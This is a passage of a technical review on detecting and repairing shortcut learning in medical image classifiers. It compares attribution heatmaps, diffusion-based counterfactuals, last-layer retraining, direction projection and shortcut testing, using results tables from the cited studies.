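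Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tested whether the heatmaps contain information that people overlook in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. For each cue, they trained 100 models with the shortcut and 100 without it on images of simple shapes. They then trained a classifier to recognise models with the shortcut from Integrated Gradients heatmaps, using 70 models of each kind, and tested it on heatmaps from the other 30 of each kind. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent, where guessing would give 50. The "hard" images belong to classes without a linked cue and don't contain the cue. 3dshapes is a dataset of rendered three-dimensional objects.

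| Cue | dSprites, all images | dSprites, hard images | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, hard images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 79.9 | 59.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Stripe | 83.1 | 68.9 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| Noise over the whole image | 71.7 | 61.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |

On 3dshapes, the classifier almost always recognised the shortcut, even in heatmaps where Cardozo and colleagues thought a person would notice no sign of it. But an auditor couldn't easily use this approach to find an unknown shortcut, because the classifier learned from 140 models whose status the researchers knew, and the cue was the same in training and testing.

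Cardozo and colleagues also found a problem with the SSIM comparison. In a test with artificial heatmaps, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 for similarity to the ideal map, while perfect maps scored 1. Adebayo and colleagues report a similarity of less than 0.001 for two random images. SSIM depends on settings such as the assumed range of pixel values, which may explain the difference. The rule of thumb for weak and strong similarity may therefore not apply to every implementation.

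### Saturated gradients and diffuse cues

A plain gradient can miss a cue whose effect has levelled off. Suppose the score for "healthy" is 10 × min(*d*, 0.5), where *d* is the darkness of a box in the image, from 0 to 1. A fully black box raises the score by 5. But the score stops rising at *d* = 0.5, so the gradient at *d* = 1 is zero and a plain gradient map leaves the box blank. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of *d* = 0 adds up the gradient along the path from 0 to 1, including the part where the score rises, so it gives the box the full 5.

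Output saturation is less of a problem for Grad-CAM. If the auditor explains the sigmoid probability instead of the raw score, every channel weight of a ResNet50 shrinks by the same factor. The heatmap gets fainter but keeps its pattern, and most software rescales it anyway.

Pixel attributions can hide a diffuse cue because they spread its credit over the whole image. Suppose a scanner's brightness raises the model's score by 5 in an image of 224 by 224 pixels. If Integrated Gradients divides the credit evenly, each pixel gets about 0.0001. A 22-by-22-pixel box with the same total effect gets about 0.01 per pixel, so it looks 100 times brighter. An auditor would see the box immediately but mistake the scanner's contribution for background noise.

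Heatmaps often assign credit unevenly across the image, which can be more misleading than even credit. If the model uses the brightness of the lungs, the heatmap highlights the lungs, just as it would if the model used signs of disease there, because a heatmap shows only location.

A diffuse cue is also redundant. Suppose the score is min(1, *a* + *b*), where *a* and *b* are the strengths of the same scanner pattern in the left and right halves of the image. If both are 1, the gradient with respect to each is zero, and covering one half doesn't change the score. Covering both halves lowers it to 0.

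The experiments fit this account. All the attribution methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the cue was known. Cardozo and colleagues' trained classifier did worse with noise than with the stripe on dSprites, but on 3dshapes the difference was less than one point. A heatmap can thus contain information about diffuse cues that a person cannot see.

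### Four cases compared

The next table gives the expected result for a box or another cue in an X-ray, assuming the auditor explains the correct class and chooses a suitable baseline.

| Case | NAVE | Grad-CAM on the last block | Integrated Gradients or LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cue dominates part of the encoder's features and the head uses it | A large cluster around the cue | A bright region, possibly as large as the cluster | Credit mostly on the cue itself |
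| The encoder represents the cue strongly but the head ignores it | The same large cluster | Nothing at the cue | Little or nothing at the cue |
| The head relies on a cue that is small in the features | A small cluster or none | A bright spot | Credit on the cue |
| The cue is diffuse | No distinct region, but perhaps different cluster shares between groups of images | A faint or misleading map | Credit spread thinly or placed on plausible anatomy |

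The first two cases differ only in the head, so retraining the head can turn one into the other. Grad-CAM can distinguish them, but a NAVE map alone can't.

In the third case, NAVE would give false reassurance. Suppose the box adds only 0.2 to one channel at 4 positions, but the head gives this channel a weight of 30. The box then contributes 24/196 to the score. If the lung channel is 1 at 60 positions and has a weight of 0.3, the lungs contribute only 18/196. The activations at the 4 box positions hardly differ from those of normal tissue, so k-means is unlikely to separate them. In the Grad-CAM heatmap, however, each box position is 20 times as bright as a lung position.

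Neither kind of map is a good starting point for a diffuse cue. If the auditor has labels for the suspected attribute, OSCAR or a probe is more useful, although a probe can't show whether the model relies on the cue.

### Whether saturation is invisible to heatmaps

Boubekki and colleagues write that NAVE reveals phenomena, including shortcut saturation, that "remain invisible to prediction-based XAI methods". But they did not apply any attribution method to the models trained with boxes, so their claim is based on how the methods work, not on an experimental result.

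The argument is correct when the head ignores the box, because the box then gets no credit. Methods that assign credit to pixels can also hide saturation when the head uses the box. For example, if the box activates 30 positions that all raise the score, LRP traces their relevance back towards the box's pixels, so the auditor finds the shortcut but can't see how many positions it affects.

The argument is weaker for Grad-CAM, because it uses some of the same activations as NAVE. In the first example of this section, Grad-CAM marked all 30 positions, so saturation would be visible. However, an auditor could easily mistake the large bright region for the usual coarseness of a Grad-CAM heatmap. A fair comparison would be to apply Grad-CAM to the same X-rays, using encoders trained with and without boxes. If the bright region grows as much as the NAVE cluster, prediction-based methods can also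 reveal saturation.

Saturation should also not be confused with the shortcut itself, which heatmaps have found several times.

An attribution method can also start from something other than the class score. Gautam and colleagues started from the similarity to a prototype. An auditor could do the same with NAVE by choosing a position that is in the box's cluster but far from the box, and starting LRP from that position's similarity to the cluster's centre. If the relevance lands on the box, the box is probably why the position is in the cluster, but if it lands on the surrounding tissue, there may be another reason.

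## Testing whether the prediction depends on the shortcut

An auditor who finds a large cluster around the black box doesn't know whether the box changes the diagnosis. To find out, they can alter the image, the encoder's features or the classifier head, and see how the predictions change. Altering the image is usually easiest because it doesn't require access to the model's internals.

### Inserting and removing the cue

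In the X-ray example, the auditor adds a box to pneumonia images and measures how much the score for "healthy" rises. They then repeat this with a grey patch, because hiding part of the lung can change the score by itself. They should compare raw scores rather than probabilities, since a probability near 0 or 1 hardly changes even when the box has a large effect.

A clear rise in the score shows that the model uses the box, but not whether the encoder or the head needs repair. If the score doesn't change, the predictions don't depend on the box, even if a concept map shows saturation. A different head trained later on the same encoder could still depend on it.

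### Generated counterfactuals

A pacemaker is much harder to insert or remove convincingly than a black box. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, introduced FastDiME, which edits such cues with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. To remove a pacemaker, it works as follows:

1. Add noise to the X-ray.
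2. Remove the noise in small steps. At each step, use the gradient of a separate pacemaker classifier to steer the image towards "no pacemaker", and penalise differences from the original.
3. In the later steps, restore the original image wherever the edit has changed little.

The classifier needs a clean image to give useful gradients. An older method, DiME, ran a whole denoising process at every step to get one. FastDiME estimates it directly:

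*x̄* = (*x*ₜ − √(1 − *α*ₜ) *ε*) / √*α*ₜ,

where *x*ₜ is the noisy image, *ε* is the noise that the network predicts and *α*ₜ sets how much of the original image remains at step *t*. This cut the time for 1,000 photographs of faces from about 12 hours to 46 minutes.

To check the test, Weng and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the positive images had the cue. They then flipped the cue in a balanced set of test images. The table gives the average absolute change in the classifiers' confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1.

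| Task and cue | 100% | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Malignant skin lesion, ruler | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Age, smile | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The change grows with the correlation in all four cases, as expected. But it isn't zero for the balanced models, partly because increases and decreases don't cancel out when they are measured as absolute values. Signed changes are easier to interpret. Removing the pacemaker lowered the most biased model's confidence by 0.40 on average and changed the balanced model's by only 0.01.

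A small effect can also mean that the edit failed. In the most biased model for collapsed lungs, adding a chest drain changed the model's confidence by 0.22, but removing one changed it by only 0.04. The generator may have left parts of the drains in place, since its drain edits changed the confidence of its own cue classifier by only 0.22 on average, compared with 0.76 for pacemaker edits. An auditor should check how much the edits change the cue classifier's confidence before concluding that a model doesn't use a cue.

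The opposite error can occur when a generator learns the same correlation as the suspect model and alters signs of disease along with the cue. To reduce this risk, Weng and colleagues trained the cue classifiers for the medical images only on patients with the disease.

### Accuracy when the correlation is broken

If the auditor has real images that break the correlation, they can compare accuracy between groups without editing any images. However, low worst-group accuracy can have causes other than a shortcut.

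Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained ResNet50s on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird and background. They tested the models on ordinary Waterbirds images and on images of the same kinds of bird against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

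| Training images | Tested on ordinary backgrounds | Tested on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Grey background only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The model trained with a perfect correlation recognised the birds well on grey, so it had features for them, but a misleading background overrode those features. But the model in the last row had no backgrounds to learn from in this training, and its worst-group accuracy was still almost the same as with the usual 95% correlation, so unfamiliar backgrounds can evidently lower accuracy as much as misleading ones.

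Comparing images of the same class with and without the cue is more informative. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) trained a ResNet50 on skin images in which only benign lesions had coloured patches. It correctly classified 65.0% of malignant lesions with a patch and 64.4% without one. The patch therefore can't explain the low accuracy on malignant lesions, but a shortage of malignant training images might (1,914, compared with 14,445 benign ones). In the same researchers' later experiment with a ResNet18, accuracy on malignant lesions was 37% with a patch and 57% without one, which suggests a shortcut.

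The smallest groups also give the least certain results. If a model is right on 60% of 50 images, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points.

### Projecting out the cue's direction

The next test alters the encoder's features. Let *a* be an image's activations, *h* a direction of length 1 that represents the cue, and *m* the average activations of images without the cue. The auditor replaces *a* with

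*a*′ = *a* − (*h* · (*a* − *m*)) *h*.

This moves every image to the clean average along *h* and leaves all other directions alone. If a linear head with weights *w* follows, the score falls by

(*w* · *h*)(*h* · (*a* − *m*)).

The second factor measures how strongly the features contain the cue, and the first how much the head uses that direction.

The auditor has to measure both the cue's remaining effect and the accuracy on images without the cue. Suppose one feature responds to the box and another to clear lungs, the head gives both a weight of 1, and *m* is 0. If *h* is (1, 0), the projection removes only the response to the box. But clear lungs and boxes occur together in the training data, so the auditor's estimate of *h* might be (0.8, 0.6), and the projection would then also remove part of the response to clear lungs.

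| Image | Activations | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box only | (5, 0) | 5 | −0.6 |
| Clear lungs only | (0, 2) | 2 | 0.32 |

The projection has removed the effect of the box along with most of the evidence from the lungs. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) calls this collateral damage. It is probably why Vitry and colleagues' suppression of colour concepts failed on Colored MNIST.

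The way the auditor finds *h* therefore matters. Pahde and colleagues warn that the weights of a classifier trained to detect the cue can point in the wrong direction, because they also compensate for other variation in the images. The auditor can instead use the difference between the average activations with and without the cue. The pairs from the insertion test are ideal for this because the two images in each pair differ only in the box.

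Pahde and colleagues tested several repairs on ResNet50s, including a reactive projection, which changes only images that appear to contain the cue. The table gives accuracy after this projection. In the biased test sets, images of every class contained the cue.

| Task and cue | Clean test set | Biased test set |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, black microscope border | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Digestive tract, timestamp | 0.97 | 0.92 |
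| Enlarged heart, increased brightness | 0.81 | 0.76 |

All the repairs improved accuracy on the biased sets, but the microscope border still lowered accuracy by 27 points after the projection, possibly because a single direction doesn't contain everything the encoder represents about the border. *ShortKit-ML*, a 2026 framework for finding shortcuts in medical images, cites evidence that biased directions can persist after a projection. An auditor should therefore repeat the insertion test after the projection. Checking that a linear probe no longer detects the cue isn't enough, because a small neural network may still recover it, as Kim and colleagues showed with patient sex.

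The choice of layer also affects the result. ICON's layer trajectories can help with this choice because they show the layers where the cue still accounts for a large share of the variance.

### Retraining only the last layer

Another test is to keep the encoder and replace the head. If a new head can classify the images without relying on the cue, the core features must have survived beside the shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues call their version deep feature reweighting (DFR):

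1. Train the whole model in the usual way.
2. Freeze the encoder and discard the head.
3. Train a new linear head on held-out images, with equal numbers from every combination of class and cue. Penalise large weights so that the head drops features it doesn't need.

They repeat the last step with ten random balanced subsets and average the weights. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
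|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |

These gains are large, and average accuracy falls because the new head no longer benefits from the correlation. But the gains don't prove that the encoders learned the core features from the biased data, because both encoders had already been trained on ImageNet. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) cites earlier work in which a new head on an ImageNet encoder reached about 88% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

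Kirichenko and colleagues' experiment with networks that had no such pretraining is better evidence. Each image had a cue in the top half, a handwritten 0 or 1, and a harder picture in the bottom half. When the cue correlated perfectly with the label, the models got 0% of the worst group right. Yet a new head recovered the core feature with high accuracy when the bottom half showed other digits or clothing. When the bottom half showed cars and trucks, the new head did not work well at a correlation of 100%, but at 99% its accuracy almost matched that of a model trained without the cue.

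The X-rays with black boxes resemble the difficult case, because the correlation is perfect and pneumonia is much harder to recognise than a box. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023), which also combined digits with photographs, shows how much an encoder can lose under these conditions. Retraining the head raised accuracy from 49.2% to 68.1%, about halfway to the 87.8% reached by a model trained without the cue. The model trained with the cue could still tell vehicles from animals 96.8% of the time, so it had lost mainly the finer distinctions.

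### What the new head learns from

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why a new head helps. They found that the features of each class did not collapse together within the usual training time. This did not support their first hypothesis, that such a collapse biases the original head and that held-out images avoid the problem.

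They then varied the ratio of small groups to large ones between 0.05 and 1, separately for the training data and the held-out data. A new head improved worst-group accuracy substantially only when the held-out data were better balanced. Its accuracy was close to that of a model trained in one stage on data with the same balance. So if retraining the head on data with the original correlation doesn't help, we can conclude little about the encoder.

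*Complexity Matters* (2024) reports that a new head can help even when it learns from the original training data, provided the penalty on its weights is strong. Hill and colleagues retrained without an explicit penalty, which may explain the difference.

Balanced numbers are not enough if the images themselves contain a new cue. Le and colleagues retrained the head of their skin-lesion model on 240 images, 60 from each group, with these results:

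| Group | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

After retraining, the model did better on both benign and malignant images with a patch. This is hard to explain if the head treats all patches alike, because a patch can't be evidence for both diagnoses. A likely explanation is that the benign images had real patches, while the researchers had pasted patches into the malignant ones. The new head could have learned to tell real patches from pasted ones. An auditor can avoid this by pasting patches into both classes.

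Le and colleagues' ResNet50, like their later ResNet18, had neurons that responded sometimes to the lesion and sometimes to the patch. The retrained head kept some of these neurons. It has only one weight per neuron, so it can't keep a neuron's response to the lesion while discarding its response to the patch.

If the last layer has lost the core feature, an earlier layer may still contain it. Hameed and colleagues trained a new head on features selected from all layers of a ResNet50. Worst-group accuracy rose from 86.0% to 88.6% on CelebA but fell from 92.8% to 90.9% on Waterbirds. On a set of skin images it rose from 67.3% to 69.7%, which could be chance, since results varied by about 2 points between runs. Earlier layers are worth trying before retraining the encoder, but these results give little reason to expect a large gain.

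### Varying how strongly the encoder represents an attribute

The test that takes the most compute trains the encoder many times. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) designed it in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* for attributes such as age, which an auditor can't paste into an image. Age can also be legitimate evidence, since many diseases become more common with age, so Brown and colleagues call its use a shortcut only if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance.

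A second head attached to the encoder predicts age, and its gradient is multiplied by a chosen factor before reaching the encoder. A positive factor makes the encoder represent age more strongly, and a negative one makes it suppress age. Each test used 125 models, trained with 25 factors and five random starts for each, to check whether the models that represented age more strongly were also less fair.

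To measure unfairness, they calculated how quickly the rates of true and false positives change with age. In the table, a positive correlation means that a stronger representation goes with more unfairness. (Effusion is fluid around the lungs.)

| Task and attribute | Training data | Rank correlation | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, age | Original | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, age | Stronger correlation with age | 0.67 | < 0.001 |
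| Effusion, age | Balanced by age | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Enlarged heart, race | Original | 0.47 | < 0.001 |
| Acne, age | Original | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The first three rows show that the test responds to the correlation in the training data. Brown and colleagues conclude that the original effusion data led to a shortcut and that the acne data did not. However, correlations of 0.22 and 0.18 are nearly the same, so the acne result is weak evidence that there is no shortcut.

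The study's clearest result concerns encoders that represented age about equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, but used that information very differently. Performance differed by about 1.6% per decade of age after training on balanced data, and by 47% after training on the data with the stronger correlation.

This test examines a training method rather than a finished model, but it also produces alternative models that the auditor can use. Some of these models were fairer than the original at detecting enlarged hearts and just as accurate. For effusion, suppressing age made predictions slightly fairer but less accurate.

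### Choosing a repair

The appropriate repair depends on the results. To judge whether core accuracy is high enough, the auditor needs a benchmark, such as an encoder trained without the cue.

| Test result | Repair |
|---|---|
| Inserting the cue has no effect | None for this head, but test any new head |
| A new head removes the cue's effect and comes close to the benchmark | Keep the new head |
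| Balanced data are too scarce for a new head, but projection removes the cue's effect and preserves core accuracy | Suppress the direction |
| Projection removes the cue's effect but lowers core accuracy | Try a new head, then retrain the encoder |
| No new head comes close to the benchmark, even with earlier layers | Retrain the encoder on corrected data |

A new head, or a projection just before the head, leaves the encoder unchanged, so the encoder's concept maps stay saturated. This may be acceptable for a single diagnostic model. If other people will build on the encoder, retraining it is safer.

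Removing concepts is especially risky when the concepts don't cover everything the model uses. In 2025, *Debugging Concept Bottlenecks through Intervention* examined models that first predict named concepts and then use a simple layer to decide. It found that deleting unwanted concepts after training isn't enough when the part that predicts the concepts is incomplete or entangled. If the "clear lungs" concept also responds to the box, deleting the "box" concept leaves the shortcut in place. The proposed method, CBDebug, has an expert remove the unwanted concepts and then retrains the model on rebalanced data.

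The auditor can easily correct the data for the black boxes by stamping them on both classes at the same rate. For attributes such as age, the auditor can drop images until the classes match. In Brown and colleagues' effusion experiment, dropping images made the models fairer and barely changed their AUROC (0.883 compared with 0.882).

If there are too few exceptions to balance the data, the auditor can guide the encoder towards known signs of disease. Corbetta, Six Dijkstra and colleagues (2025), in *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, add a penalty during training:

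1 − cos(*a*, *â*),

where *â* is the part of the activations *a* that lies along the directions of the desired concepts. The penalty is 0 if the activations contain nothing else. To find these directions, they paste signs of disease into healthy images and compare them with images that contain pasted healthy tissue, so pasting alone can't distinguish the two. The method made models more robust to added cues in synthetic images and in photographs of the retina. It requires examples of the core feature, though, and for a diffuse finding such as pneumonia these are much harder to cut out and paste than a black box.
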